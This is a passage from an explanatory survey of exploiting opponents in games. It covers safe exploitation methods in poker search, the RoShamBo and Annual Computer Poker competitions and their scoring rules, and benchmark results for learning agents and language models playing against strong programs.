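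OX-Search gains when the blueprint leaves room for improvement. If a finer solution could save 10 mbb against every holding, OX-Search may give up that saving against unlikely holdings to save more against likely ones. The paper proves that OX-Search's improvement against an opponent who then plays perfectly is at least (1 − e)δ. Here δ is the largest improvement available against every holding at once, and e measures the error in the model's probabilities. A bad model can remove the guaranteed gain but cannot turn it into a loss.

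In practice, the program enforces the limits by penalizing violations, and a penalty that is too small allows some of them. The paper shows that these violations increase exploitability by at most the range of payoffs divided by the penalty weight. In the Flop hold'em experiments, that weight was 1/8, so the bound is eight times the range of payoffs, too loose to rule out any possible increase. Some strategies broke the limits in Liar's Dice, another test game.

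The measured results were better than this bound suggests. In both Leduc hold'em and Flop hold'em, OX-Search was less exploitable than the blueprint, even with large errors in the model. Its winnings were similar to those of Safe Exploitation Search in Leduc hold'em and higher in Flop hold'em. It also did better when the experimenters modelled one opponent and then substituted a stronger one. But the opponents were again close to equilibrium, and the plotted winnings range only from about −10 to 20 mbb/game. Part of the improvement in Flop hold'em came simply from better play, because the search divided the opponent's holdings into 400 groups and the blueprint used only 200. Against weaker opponents in Leduc hold'em, OX-Search won less than the riskier methods.

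### Mistakes beyond the search horizon

A program that assumes perfect play beyond the point where its search stops can overlook an opponent's largest errors. In an example from Milec and colleagues, the opponent hides a coin, placing it heads up two times in three, and the program wins a point for guessing correctly. If the program correctly guesses tails, the opponent can give it 10 points instead of 1, and this opponent always makes that mistake.

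Guessing tails earns 10/3 on average, and guessing heads earns 2/3. Equilibrium play, which guesses heads and tails equally often, earns 2. A program whose search stops before the opponent's last choice assumes the opponent will give only 1 point, so it guesses heads and earns 2/3. This is less than equilibrium play earns, even though the program has a perfect model of the opponent.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) replaces the value function. At the edge of the search, each player instead chooses a strategy for the rest of the game from a small set called a portfolio. The program replaces the modelled opponent's choice with the model itself, then plays out sample continuations to estimate how well each of its own strategies would do.

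If the portfolios contained every possible strategy, the method would produce an exact restricted Nash response. But that would require about 10²⁵ strategies even for Battleships on a 5 × 5 board with two small ships, so the program uses a few varied ones.

On a 2 × 2 board with a one-square ship, Milec and colleagues tested an opponent who always shoots at the top-left square last. A search that assumed perfect later play won 25 per cent of games, the value of the game, until it looked three of the opponent's moves ahead. The new method won every game when it looked only one move ahead. Its portfolio contained four strategies, each avoiding a different square, so it was well suited to finding this habit. In a larger game, a small portfolio might not contain a good reply to the opponent's mistake.

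The method was also tested in Leduc hold'em against four simple opponents, which were aggressive or passive in different betting rounds, and against 1,000 random strategies.

| Opponent | Winnings assuming perfect later play | Winnings using the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.3 |
| Second | 5 | 5 |
| Third | 1 | 4.2 |
| Fourth | 3 | 5 |
| Random strategies (average) | 2.475 | 2.536 |

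The reported twofold gain therefore applies to opponents whose main mistakes come late in the hand. Against random strategies, the gain was only about 2.5 per cent. Both methods in the table used p = 1, so neither limited its risk. In a separate comparison against the first opponent, the older method did better for very small p because it had an exact value function. Above p = 0.2, the new method did better and came very close to a full restricted Nash response.

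### What "safe" means in each method

| Method | What it uses from the model | Limit on exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Exploitation Search | Likely holdings | A bound that can become infinite when the model is far from equilibrium |
| Depth-limited restricted Nash response | Holdings and actions within the search | The gain against the model times p/(1 − p), plus errors |
| OX-Search | Likely holdings | The blueprint's exploitability, if the penalty is large enough |
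| Adapting Beyond Depth-limit | Holdings and all later actions | The same as a restricted Nash response in the ideal version |

In the practical version of Adapting Beyond Depth-limit, the free opponent also has to choose from a small portfolio of strategies. The program may therefore underestimate how much it could lose to an opponent who uses other strategies.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's meaning is stronger than any of these, because it guarantees the value of the game over a whole match. The limits above apply to each hand separately, so the possible loss grows with the length of the match. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* suggests using its search within a budget of expected winnings. But that budget would depend on the quantities in the paper's bound, which a program usually can't calculate in a large game.

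### Is adaptation safety a sensible correction?

The case for adaptation safety is that a no-limit hold'em program has no exact equilibrium strategy to give up. If it does not exploit the opponent, it will play its blueprint, so the blueprint is the relevant comparison. A limit relative to the blueprint is also easier to check, because the program only needs to compare the opponent's old and new values at the start of the subgame, without knowing how exploitable the blueprint is.

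The argument against this definition is that it allows almost any new strategy if the blueprint is bad. Jeary and Turrini's prime-safety has the same problem when the starting strategy is bad. Some leading no-limit hold'em programs could lose over 3,000 mbb/game, and if a blueprint can lose that much, the definition allows a new strategy that loses just as much.

Two strategies with the same exploitability can also carry different risks against real opponents. The worst counter-strategy to a blueprint may be so complicated that nobody finds it, whereas an opponent may easily guess how a program has adapted to them. In the rock-paper-scissors example, someone who always played Scissors and switched to Paper after the program adapted would win 1/4 of a point per round, but Paper would only have tied with the blueprint. OX-Search's stricter rule prevents this problem because it does not let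 any of the opponent's choices become more valuable.

Adaptation safety is therefore a sensible standard for deciding whether to replace a blueprint, but a strategy that meets it is not necessarily safe in the usual sense. Establishing that kind of safety also requires evidence that the blueprint itself is hard to exploit. When a player has an equilibrium strategy, the two standards coincide.

### From supplied models to real opponents

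All four methods start with an opponent model and leave building it to other techniques. Some researchers have trained programs to adapt without a separate model. Milec and colleagues describe a neural network by Wu and colleagues that adapts quickly to new opponents during play but has no safety guarantee. Milec and colleagues also mention a learning method by Xu, Chen and Chen that was tested in full no-limit hold'em. They could not compare it with their own method because its developers had not disclosed details of the opponents.

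The opponents in the search experiments above were all computer strategies, and the program received either their exact probabilities or a version with controlled errors. Against a human, the program would have to build its model from limited observations. That model would probably be least reliable in rare situations late in a hand, and Adapting Beyond Depth-limit needs predictions about those situations to find late mistakes.

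## Rock-paper-scissors tournaments

A program in a rock-paper-scissors tournament has to model its opponent during the match, while its opponent tries to do the same. The game isolates the value of exploitation because choosing each move at random with equal probability always averages zero, so anything a program wins on average comes from predicting its opponents. Strictly safe exploitation is impossible in this game, which means every program that tries to win has to accept some risk.

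### The two RoShamBo competitions

Darse Billings of the University of Alberta ran the First International RoShamBo Programming Competition in September 1999 and a second in July 2000. RoShamBo is another name for rock-paper-scissors. Every program played every other in matches of 1,000 rounds. A program could see all earlier moves in the match but did not know who its opponent was and could not remember previous matches. According to Bédard-Couture and Kharma's *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm*, a final score within 50 points of zero was a tie. Two players who both chose each move at random with equal probability would exceed that margin in only about one match in twenty.

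There were two rankings. The open ranking added up the points from all matches, which favoured programs that beat weak opponents heavily. The other, "Best of the Best", favoured programs that could beat strong opponents, even by a small margin. Billings announced this second ranking as a series of eliminations that would leave only the strongest programs, while Bédard-Couture and Kharma describe it as a count of matches won.

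Entrants could not submit a program that played at random. Billings (1999), in *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, told them that such a program was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack" because it cannot exploit weaker ones. He called equilibrium play "optimal" and exploitative play "maximal". He also told entrants he would add some weak programs. One of these always played Rock, and another repeated Rock, Paper and Scissors in order. With weak programs in the field, a player who drew every match would not win.

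Iocaine Powder, written by Dan Egnor, won in 1999. It won all 25 runs of the open tournament and finished first in all six sets of "Best of the Best" tournaments, according to results quoted by Boing Boing (2002). It came third in 2000, behind Greenberg by Andrzej Nagorko and Meminator by Doug Meserve, according to the International Computer Games Association's *Roshambo* page. By then, the other entrants had been able to study its source code. Bédard-Couture and Kharma describe Greenberg as a direct descendant of Iocaine Powder.

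### How Iocaine Powder works

The program takes its name from a poison in the film *The Princess Bride*, in which two men try to outguess each other about which cup is poisoned. It chooses each move in four steps:

1. Several predictors each guess the opponent's next move. One guesses at random, and another chooses the opponent's most frequent move. Others look for an earlier point in the match where the moves followed the same pattern as the most recent ones, and predict that the opponent will do what they did then. These pattern-matchers use six different lengths of history.
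2. The program derives six possible replies from each predictor.
3. It checks how many points each way of choosing a reply would have won in earlier rounds.
4. It plays the reply recommended by the most successful one.

The first three replies deal with an opponent who may be thinking ahead. Suppose that a predictor says Rock.

| What the opponent does | Opponent's move | Program's reply |
|---|---|---|
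| Plays as predicted | Rock | Paper |
| Expects Paper and counters it | Scissors | Rock |
| Expects Rock and counters it | Paper | Scissors |

An opponent who reasoned one step further would expect Scissors and play Rock, which is where the table began. The moves then repeat, so three replies cover any depth of "he thinks that I think" reasoning.

The other three replies assume that the opponent is using the same predictor against Iocaine Powder. For the first, the program applies the predictor to its own past moves to find the move the opponent would expect. If that move is Rock, the opponent should play Paper, so the program plays Scissors. The remaining two, as before, allow for an opponent who thinks further ahead.

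The program can evaluate all these methods after every round, including those it did not use, because it can use the opponent's move to work out what each reply would have scored. If an opponent starts to anticipate the simple reply, that reply's score falls and the score of the reply that counters this anticipation rises, so the program switches to the counter.

The random guess limits the program's losses to an opponent who predicts better. It scores about zero on average, so if all the other methods have been losing, it has the best record and the program plays randomly. The program must still lose some points before it switches, and a clever opponent could lead it to choose the wrong method.

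### Measuring winnings and losses separately

In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 programs from the two competitions, of which 25 were entries and 18 were supplied by the organiser. They ran 1,000 matches between each pair. A program's overall score is its average score per match against the whole group, minus its average loss per match to the member that beats it most heavily.

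| Program | Average winnings per match | Largest average loss | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| Phasenbott | 232.2 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| RussRocker4 | 172.3 | 529.8 | −357.4 |
| Random play | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Always Rock | −610.1 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.1 |

These figures come from the new matches, not the original tournaments. Greenberg won nearly 0.3 points per round from the average opponent, while random play broke even, apart from small chance differences. Random play came 17th out of 43 by overall score but 27th by winnings, so Billings's forecast was about right.

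RussRocker4 had finished fourth in 1999, although one program in this group beats it by an average of 530 points per match.

The largest loss to a member of the group is only a lower limit on a program's exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues also trained eight learning agents against each program and took the best result, which raised the average measured exploitability from 316 to 420 points. An opponent could do even better against a deterministic program by running an exact copy of it, predicting every move and winning all 1,000 rounds. Greenberg's figure of 3.6 therefore means that none of these 42 opponents found a way to exploit Greenberg, but a purpose-built opponent might.

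Before the first competition, some participants argued that the winner would be whichever program happened to suit the field. Billings replied that strong programs would defeat a large field of weaker ones regardless of its exact makeup. Iocaine Powder's success in both years supports his view of the ranking. However, how much a program wins depends heavily on which opponents take part, as a language model's results in the same benchmark show.

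### Learning agents and a language model

Lanctot and colleagues tested several kinds of learning program against the 43 entrants. A selection of the results is below.

| Learning program | Average winnings per match | Largest average loss | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopRL, trained against the entrants and a copy of itself | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla language model, 70 billion parameters | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
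| Regret minimiser with six simple rules | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| IMPALA, trained only against a copy | 16.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Chinchilla language model, 400 million parameters | 110.1 | 323.0 | −212.9 |

Reinforcement-learning agents that trained only against copies of themselves won almost nothing. (The paper lists an overall score of 8.10 for one such agent, but its figures for winnings and losses give −9.14.) An agent designed to approach equilibrium also won about nothing. This is unsurprising, because training against a player with no lasting habits does not teach an agent to recognise and exploit such habits.

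The regret minimiser learns during the match. It chooses among rules such as repeating the opponent's last move or playing the move that beats it, and gives more weight to rules that would have done well. Another version learns separately for each combination of recent moves. With one variant of the learning rule, extending this version's memory from one previous round to two raised its winnings only from 170 to 174 points, but raised its largest loss from 64 to 122. As in the hold'em experiments, a more detailed model can be easier to exploit without winning much more.

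Chinchilla received no training in the game. The researchers gave it the moves so far, asked it to predict the opponent's next one, and played the counter. The largest version finished behind only three of the original programs. However, it won about two-thirds of its points from six of the 43 opponents, including the program that always plays Rock and the one that cycles through the three moves. It lost to Greenberg, Iocaine Powder and several other strong entrants.

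PopRL did best because it trained against the programs it would face. In each training match, it played either one of the 43 entrants or, with a fixed probability, another PopRL agent that could find its weaknesses. This training method is similar to a restricted Nash response. PopRL won slightly more than Iocaine Powder but was also more exploitable.

To see whether an agent could exploit unfamiliar opponents, the researchers trained IMPALA against 33 of the programs and tested it against the other ten. It won 120 to 130 points per match, compared with about 220 when it trained and played against all 43. The programs evidently share some habits. In a separate test, a neural network trained on 30 of them correctly predicted 55.7 per cent of the moves the other 13 made against each other, compared with a third for random guessing.

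If a player predicts correctly with probability a, always plays the counter, and is equally likely to tie or lose when wrong, the average gain per round is

a − (1 − a)/2 = (3a − 1)/2

An accuracy of 55.7 per cent would therefore yield about 335 points per match. IMPALA won far fewer points against unfamiliar programs, but the results aren't directly comparable because the network only predicted games between other programs, whereas IMPALA's opponents could adapt to its moves.

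### Opponents with known biases

A player can win much more against an opponent whose habit is fixed and known. Blum and Dutz (2024), in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, prove that a player who sees only the opponent's moves, and is never told the rules or the score, can win nearly every round even though the opponent knows the rules. The result covers symmetric games with wins, ties and losses in which every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. If some action lost to no other, an opponent could repeat it and never lose.

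Suppose the opponent always plays a move that would have beaten the player's previous one. The player can learn what beats each action by trying each once and recording the opponent's move in the following round, which takes four rounds in rock-paper-scissors. If the player's last move was Rock, the opponent will now play Paper. The player has already seen this opponent answer Paper with Scissors, so the player wins by playing Scissors, and can win every later round the same way.

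The table shows how many rounds the player might fail to win against three such opponents, in a game with n actions.

| Opponent's habit | General limit | Rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Counters the player's last move | n + 1 | 4 |
| Counters the player's least-used move, as if it were "due" | 3n − 1 | 8 |
| Repeats a winning move and changes after a tie or loss | 2n² − 2n + 1 | 13 |

Predicting an opponent's moves is not enough if those moves don't reveal what beats them. Someone who doesn't know the rules can learn nothing useful from an opponent who always plays Rock, so no method guarantees even one win. A player may also face either of two opponents who behave identically. One always counters the player's last move in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The other always plays the move that loses to the player's last move, but in a reversed version where Rock beats Paper, Paper beats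 Scissors and Scissors beats Rock. The reply that wins in one game loses in the other, so a player who doesn't know which game they are in cannot guarantee an average score above zero, although they could win nearly every round against either opponent if they knew.

These proofs require the opponent to follow a deterministic rule and never abandon it. Blum and Dutz cite evidence that people tend to repeat winning moves and change losing ones, but a tendency does not meet this requirement. They leave opponents who choose partly at random to future work, and note that some, such as regret minimisers, can prevent a player from gaining more than the value of the game.

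### Going back to random play

A losing player in rock-paper-scissors can stop the losses by choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability. In the discussion before the first competition, participants suggested using a predictive program while it was winning and playing randomly otherwise. A player who switches to random play after falling 20 points behind, and never switches back, has an expected total of at least −20. The program that always played Rock had no such rule and lost nearly all 1,000 points to its strongest opponents. Much of the gain from exploitation in these tournaments therefore depends on weak players continuing to lose when they could stop.

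To use this escape, a player must know the equilibrium strategy and be able to carry it out. People find it difficult to randomise without dice or some other aid. In the same discussion, Perry Friedman, who ran a program that people could play online, wrote that most players avoid choosing Rock ten times in a row because it doesn't look random. Of 43 people who had played at least 500 rounds against his program, only 16 had a positive score, even though the site kept each person's best result. Programs can have trouble with randomness too. One entrant figured out how the tournament's random-number generator worked and beat the random player in every round, so Billings excluded that entry from the official event.

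Blum and Dutz describe a method called Copycat, from earlier work by Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz, that doesn't require knowing the equilibrium. In a symmetric game, the player plays Rock against Paper about as often as Paper against Rock, and does the same for every other pair, so the wins and losses nearly cancel. This works when there are only a few actions and both players see every choice, and a losing hold'em player has no comparably simple way to stop losing.

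## The Annual Computer Poker Competition

In 2006, universities and hobbyists began entering poker programs in a tournament that became the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Like the RoShamBo contests, it ranked programs in two ways. AAAI, the artificial-intelligence association that hosted it, announced in 2007 that the judges would look for robustness (the ability to beat any opponent head-to-head) and for the ability to learn to exploit weaker opponents for more money. A program could do very well on one ranking and badly on the other.

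### Total bankroll and instant run-off

Under both scoring rules, every program plays every other for thousands of hands. The total bankroll rule adds up each program's winnings against all its opponents. Instant run-off, as Spice describes it in *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest* (2016), eliminates the program with the lowest total in each round. The remaining programs' totals are then recalculated without their matches against it, and the process repeats until one program is left.

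Suppose A beats B by 10, B beats C by 300 and A beats C by 100.

| Program | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +10 | +100 | 110 |
| B | −10 | – | +300 | 290 |
| C | −100 | −300 | – | −400 |

B wins on bankroll even though it loses to A, because it takes 200 more than A does from C, the weakest program. Instant run-off eliminates C first, which leaves only the match between A and B, so A wins.

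Apart from luck and exact ties, an exact equilibrium program wins the run-off. Poker is zero-sum, so the totals of the programs still in the contest add up to zero, and an exact equilibrium program expects a total of at least zero in every round. It can't be alone in last place, because every other total would then be positive and the sum would exceed zero. Under the bankroll rule, it can finish behind any number of programs that win more from weak opponents. The real entrants at best approximated an equilibrium, so the run-off did not fully protect them.

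Each match lasted 1,000 hands in 2006 and 3,000 hands by 2011. Littman and Zinkevich explain in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* that the organisers reduced the effect of luck by replaying every match with the same cards and the seats reversed, and that they reset the programs after each match. A program could therefore use only what it learned within one match or what its designers had built in beforehand.

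### Winners under the two rules

The table lists two-player events. The Hyperborean programs came from the University of Alberta, and the GS and Tartanian programs from Carnegie Mellon University.

| Year | Game | Highest bankroll | Winner of the run-off or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Limit | Hyperborean | Hyperborean |
| 2008 | Limit | GS4-Beta | Hyperborean08-Equilibrium |
| 2008 | No-limit | Tartanian2-Beta | Hyperborean08 |
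| 2010 | Limit | PULPO | Rockhopper |
| 2010 | No-limit | Tartanian4 | Hyperborean |
| 2012 | Limit | Slumbot | Slumbot |
| 2012 | No-limit | Little.Rock | Hyperborean |
| 2014 | No-limit | Tartanian7 | Tartanian7 |
| 2016 | No-limit | Baby Tartanian8 | Baby Tartanian8 |
| 2017 | No-limit | Intermission | Intermission |

Up to 2012, different programs won under the two rules in five of these seven events. From 2014 on, the same program won under both.

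The first contest showed how much a bankroll score can depend on one opponent. In the bankroll tournament, Monash BPP lost 723 mb/h to Hyperborean and 527 to BluffBot, but won 1,168 from Teddy, the weakest of the four entrants. It finished third with an average of −27 mb/h. A second tournament counted how many opponents each program beat, and Monash BPP faced GS2 instead of Teddy. It lost to all three opponents, by an average of 636 mb/h. Littman and Zinkevich note that the entrants used very little learning, so Monash BPP's large win over Teddy probably didn't come from adapting to it.

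### 2008

In the 2008 limit event, nine programs each played 60,000 hands against every opponent. This table, calculated from the results in *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary*, shows how the five strongest programs earned their averages, in mb/h.

| Program | Average against the other four | Average against two PokeMinn entries | Against GUS | Against Dr. Sahbak | Overall average | Opponents beaten |
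|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS4-Beta | −29 | 157 | 695 | 713 | 201 | 4 of 8 |
| Hyperborean08-Online | 6 | 193 | 520 | 616 | 194 | 6 of 8 |
| Hyperborean08-Equilibrium | 15 | 172 | 476 | 566 | 181 | 8 of 8 |
| Ian Fellows | −1 | 154 | 467 | 532 | 163 | 6 of 8 |
| GGValuta | 9 | 144 | 452 | 494 | 159 | 6 of 8 |

GS4-Beta lost to all four of the other strong programs but still had the highest bankroll, because it won far more from GUS and Dr. Sahbak. Without those two entrants, its average would have been 33 mb/h, fifth among the remaining seven programs. Hyperborean08-Equilibrium won the other ranking, which that year was based on the number of matches won. Its narrowest victory, by 2 mb/h over its sister program, was well within the margin of error.

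The results do not establish that GS4-Beta was designed to exploit opponents. Its developers' earlier program, GS2, used automated abstraction and equilibrium computation, and Ganzfried and Sandholm used the later GS5 as the near-equilibrium starting point for their adaptive program. GS4-Beta may well have been an equilibrium approximation too, with imperfections that made it slightly weaker against strong opponents and happened to help it against weak ones.

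In 2009, Johanson and Bowling described a similar pattern in the bankroll events of the two most recent contests. Both winners lost to some opponents but won enough from the weakest to finish first. They add that many of the top programs targeted a weakness their designers only suspected many opponents would have. Such a program can win a bankroll event without adapting during the match.

The 2008 no-limit event had four entrants and used only the run-off. Tartanian2-Beta had the highest bankroll, an average of 1.38 small bets per hand, because it won 5.37 per hand from the University of Ballarat's program. It lost about 0.6 per hand to both BluffBot 3.0 and Hyperborean08. The run-off eliminated Ballarat first and Tartanian2-Beta second. Hyperborean08 then beat BluffBot by 0.11, so the top three finished in the reverse of their bankroll order.

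### 2010 and 2012

By 2010, some teams were entering different programs for the two rules. The results from the University of Alberta (2010) list a separate version of Hyperborean for each limit event. The bankroll version finished second to Marv Andersen's PULPO, and the run-off version finished third behind David Lin's Rockhopper and GGValuta. In no-limit, Carnegie Mellon came first on bankroll and third in the run-off, while Alberta came third on bankroll and first in the run-off. The designers evidently expected the two rules to reward different play, but it is unclear from the rankings alone whether the bankroll entries adapted during a match or used another fixed strategy.

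The 2012 limit results are the contest's best evidence that a program can win on bankroll without trying to exploit anyone. Slumbot, by the hobbyist Eric Jackson, won both events with an approximate equilibrium strategy. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, which a member of the Alberta team wrote, Jackson computed the strategy over four months on low-end machines, using counterfactual regret minimisation and storing the data on disk because memory was limited. The large disk space let Slumbot use very little abstraction, so it came closer to an equilibrium than any other entrant.

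The Alberta bankroll entry generated new strategies during play and finished fourth. It won more than before from a few opponents, but in many cases the team's fixed equilibrium strategy would have done better. According to the article, many other entrants may also have been close to equilibrium, leaving little to exploit. If so, the result reflects the quality of the field as much as the merits of equilibrium play.

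In the no-limit event of the same year, Hyperborean lost no matches and won the run-off. It had no method for exploiting weaknesses and came second on bankroll to Rod Byrnes's Little.Rock, which won by taking a lot of chips from some of the weaker entrants.

### 2014 to 2017

Tartanian7 won both no-limit categories in 2014. In each event, the University of Alberta lists three programs below Tartanian7, with no statistically significant difference among those three. There was no competition in 2015.

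Early reports of the 2016 contest placed Baby Tartanian8 first on bankroll but third in the run-off. The run-off result was wrong, and Waugh (2016), the contest's chair, explained why in *ACPC 2016*. He had run additional matches to separate the top four programs using 64-bit random seeds, but the dealing program took 32-bit ones. All the additional matches therefore used the same sequence of cards, which cut the effective sample between the top programs to two. After he reran the matches, Baby Tartanian8 came first, Slumbot second and Act1 third, and this order was statistically significant. The corrected run-off showed that Baby Tartanian8 was best under both rules, as Spice and Froelich reported in *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition*.

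Baby Tartanian8 was a smaller version of a strategy that its designers had computed on a supercomputer the previous autumn. It had to fit into 200 gigabytes, and the processing limit ruled out sophisticated calculation during play. Its bankroll win therefore probably did not come from elaborate adaptation to opponents.

In 2017, Intermission averaged 330 mbb/game against the whole field and PokerBot5 averaged 327. Waugh (2017), in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, reports just over 65 per cent confidence in that order. But PokerBot5 finished only fifth in the run-off. Waugh also gives each program's average against the programs that finished above it in the run-off. Combining the two averages gives only an approximate figure for what each program won from everyone else, because at least two teams entered different programs in the two events.

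| Program | Average against all opponents | Run-off place | Average against those above it | Approximate average against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PokerBot5 | 327 | 5th | −209 | 595 |
| ASHE | 139 | 8th | −198 | 610 |
| Slumbot | 34 | 6th | −107 | 135 |

ASHE beat Slumbot on bankroll by winning a great deal from the five weakest programs. Slumbot averaged 135 mbb/game against those five, ASHE and Rembrant6. If it broke even with ASHE and Rembrant6, it averaged about 190 mbb/game against the other five, less than a third of what ASHE won from them.

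Waugh's results show how much PokerBot5 and ASHE won from weak programs, but not how. These figures could come from a program that modelled its opponents, or from a fixed strategy that suited weak opponents but had a flaw that strong ones exploited.

### Implicit modelling

*Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (Bard, Johanson and colleagues, 2013) gives the clearest account of an entry designed for the bankroll event. The program starts with a few counter-strategies and estimates only how much each would win from the current opponent. Bard and colleagues call these estimates an implicit model. The program does not estimate how often the opponent takes each action in each situation, because that would require far more hands than a match provides. With four counter-strategies, the implicit model consists of four numbers, however complicated the game is.

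Bard and colleagues did the slow work before the match, using records of thirteen programs from the 2010 competition, with at least 8.4 million hands for each and all cards visible. For each program they computed a data-biased response, a counter-strategy that relies more on the data where there are more observations, and limited its exploitability to about 100 mbb/game within its own abstraction. The same calculation produced a mimic of each program, which follows the recorded play where data are plentiful and otherwise plays defensively against the counter-strategy.

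Bard and colleagues then chose a small portfolio by repeatedly adding the response that most increased the possible winnings against the mimics, assuming the player always knew which response to use. Suppose there are three responses and two mimics, with these winnings:

| Response | Against the first mimic | Against the second mimic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Q | 90 | 45 | 135 |
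| R | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The method picks P first. Adding Q would raise the best possible total from 140 to 145, but adding R raises it to 180, so R comes next. R is the worst response on its own, but it does well against the opponent that P handles badly, while Q does well mostly against the same opponents as P. Each addition raises the total by less as the portfolio grows. For problems with this property, picking greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the value of the best portfolio of the same size. In the actual selection, the method reduced thirteen responses to four.

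### Choosing a response during the match

During play, the program has to try the responses to find out which works best, while using the best one as much as possible. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the gambler's problem of choosing among slot machines. Bard and colleagues used a modified version of an algorithm named Exp4. If U is the estimated total that a response would have won so far, the response receives a weight proportional to

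e^(ηU)

With η set to 0.025, a response that is 40 units ahead of another gets about 2.7 times its weight. The program mixes all the responses according to these weights, but gives each one a weight of at least 2 per cent.

A single hand gives information about every response. The opponent cannot see the program's private cards, so they could have made the same bets if the program had held other cards. The program calculates how each response would have done with every possible private hand, given what the opponent did. It also considers earlier points where it could have folded. It adjusts for how often each response would have made the program's actual bets. For example, if a response makes them twice as often as the mixture does, the result counts double for that response.

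This adjustment works only if the mixture has some chance of making every bet that any of the responses would make, and the minimum weight ensures that it does. The drawback is that responses other than the best one keep at least 6 per cent of the total weight when there are four responses, and at least 24 per cent when there are thirteen.

The Alberta group had used UCB1 in 2007 to make a similar choice among counter-strategies. Bard and colleagues object that UCB1's guarantees assume no adversary controls the rewards, which is false in poker. UCB1 also plays one response at a time, so the program cannot learn about the other responses from the same hand without risking a biased estimate.

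### How much it gained

Bard and colleagues first tested the program in 3,000-hand matches against the mimics. The fixed near-equilibrium strategy had a considerably larger abstraction than the counter-strategies, which should have helped it. The table gives average winnings in mbb/game. The 95 per cent margins are at most 7, except for UCB1 against the four mimics, where the margin is about 13.

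| Method | Against the four mimics behind the small portfolio | Against all thirteen mimics |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed near-equilibrium strategy | 368.7 | 174.3 |
| One fixed response to the four programs' pooled data | 682.6 | 275.4 |
| UCB1 | 680.4 | 274.9 |
| Implicit modelling, thirteen responses | 660.0 | 290.1 |
| Implicit modelling, four responses | 732.5 | 292.9 |

Implicit modelling with four responses won nearly twice as much as equilibrium play against the four mimics it had prepared for, and about two-thirds more against all thirteen. The single fixed response achieved about 85 per cent of this gain in both tests without adapting during the match. Choosing among responses during play added another 50 mbb/game against the four mimics and about 18 against the thirteen.

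Bard and colleagues also ran both portfolios against the real programs from the 2011 competition, though none of the counter-strategies used data from that year. In the original limit bankroll event, Calamari had won with 276 mbb/game and the Alberta entry had come third with 224. When the four-response program replaced the Alberta entry, it averaged 317, well ahead of Calamari's 277. The thirteen-response program averaged 290 compared with Calamari's 275, but the difference was not statistically significant.

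This second test is more realistic because the opponents were new, but it does not measure the gain over an equilibrium strategy. Bard and colleagues do not describe the original entry as an equilibrium strategy, so the rise from 224 to 317 may partly reflect other differences between the two programs.

The gain also came almost entirely from the five weakest programs. Only the Alberta program changed, so each opponent's average moved only because of its match against Alberta. TellBot was already losing 738 mbb/game, about as much as a player who folds every hand. Its average fell by another 45 mbb/game, which accounts for about half of Alberta's improvement. The averages of the nine best other programs stayed the same or rose by 1 or 2 mbb/game.

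### Can the contest settle the matter?

These results suggest that a program can win much more than equilibrium play does against a field that contains very weak players, and that a designer can achieve much of that gain with knowledge gathered beforehand. The evidence that adapting during a match helps is weaker. It comes mainly from the experiments by Bard and colleagues, who compared several methods against the same opponents. The official rankings never included such a comparison. The closest was between Alberta's two limit entries in 2008, when Hyperborean08-Online averaged 13 mb/h more than Hyperborean08-Equilibrium. If Hyperborean08-Online adapted during play, as its name suggests, adaptation added about 7 per cent to the team's winnings.

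Comparisons between years are even less reliable. Slumbot finished second in the 2016 no-limit run-off, but in 2017 five programs finished above it and beat it by an average of 107 mbb/game. When the leading programs improve, a sound equilibrium strategy wins less from them and an exploitative strategy has fewer opponents it can exploit. If a few very weak programs enter, both strategies win more under bankroll scoring, even if the leading programs have not changed.

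Exploiting weaker opponents probably still helped in the later no-limit competitions, even though the winners took both the bankroll and run-off titles. In 2017, PokerBot5 finished less than 3 mbb/game behind the winner on bankroll, despite losing heavily to the programs that finished above it in the run-off. It could have won the bankroll title if the bottom half of the field had been slightly weaker.

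### What replaced the competition

The competition ended in 2018. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) name Slumbot as the last winner and explain that the competition's strict computing limits no longer suited programs that calculate their strategies during play. In 2021, Jackson gave the public online access to Slumbot so that others could test their programs against it.

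The GTO Wizard Benchmark, run by a company that makes poker-training software, uses the competition's rules. Every program plays the same opponent, GTO Wizard AI, which approximates an equilibrium and beat Slumbot by 194 mbb/game over 150,000 hands. The benchmark uses AIVAT to remove much of the luck from the results, so a test needs only a tenth as many hands. Provost and colleagues had large language models play 5,000 hands each without poker software. These are some of the results from March 2026, converted to mbb/game, with the standard deviation of each match.

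| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −160 ± 30 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −178 ± 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 45 |
| Folds whenever it can | −646 ± 33 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 |
| Always goes all in | −3,806 ± 43 |

The best model lost more than three times what a strong professional usually wins, although GPT-4 had lost more than eight times as much. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2 per cent of hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits.

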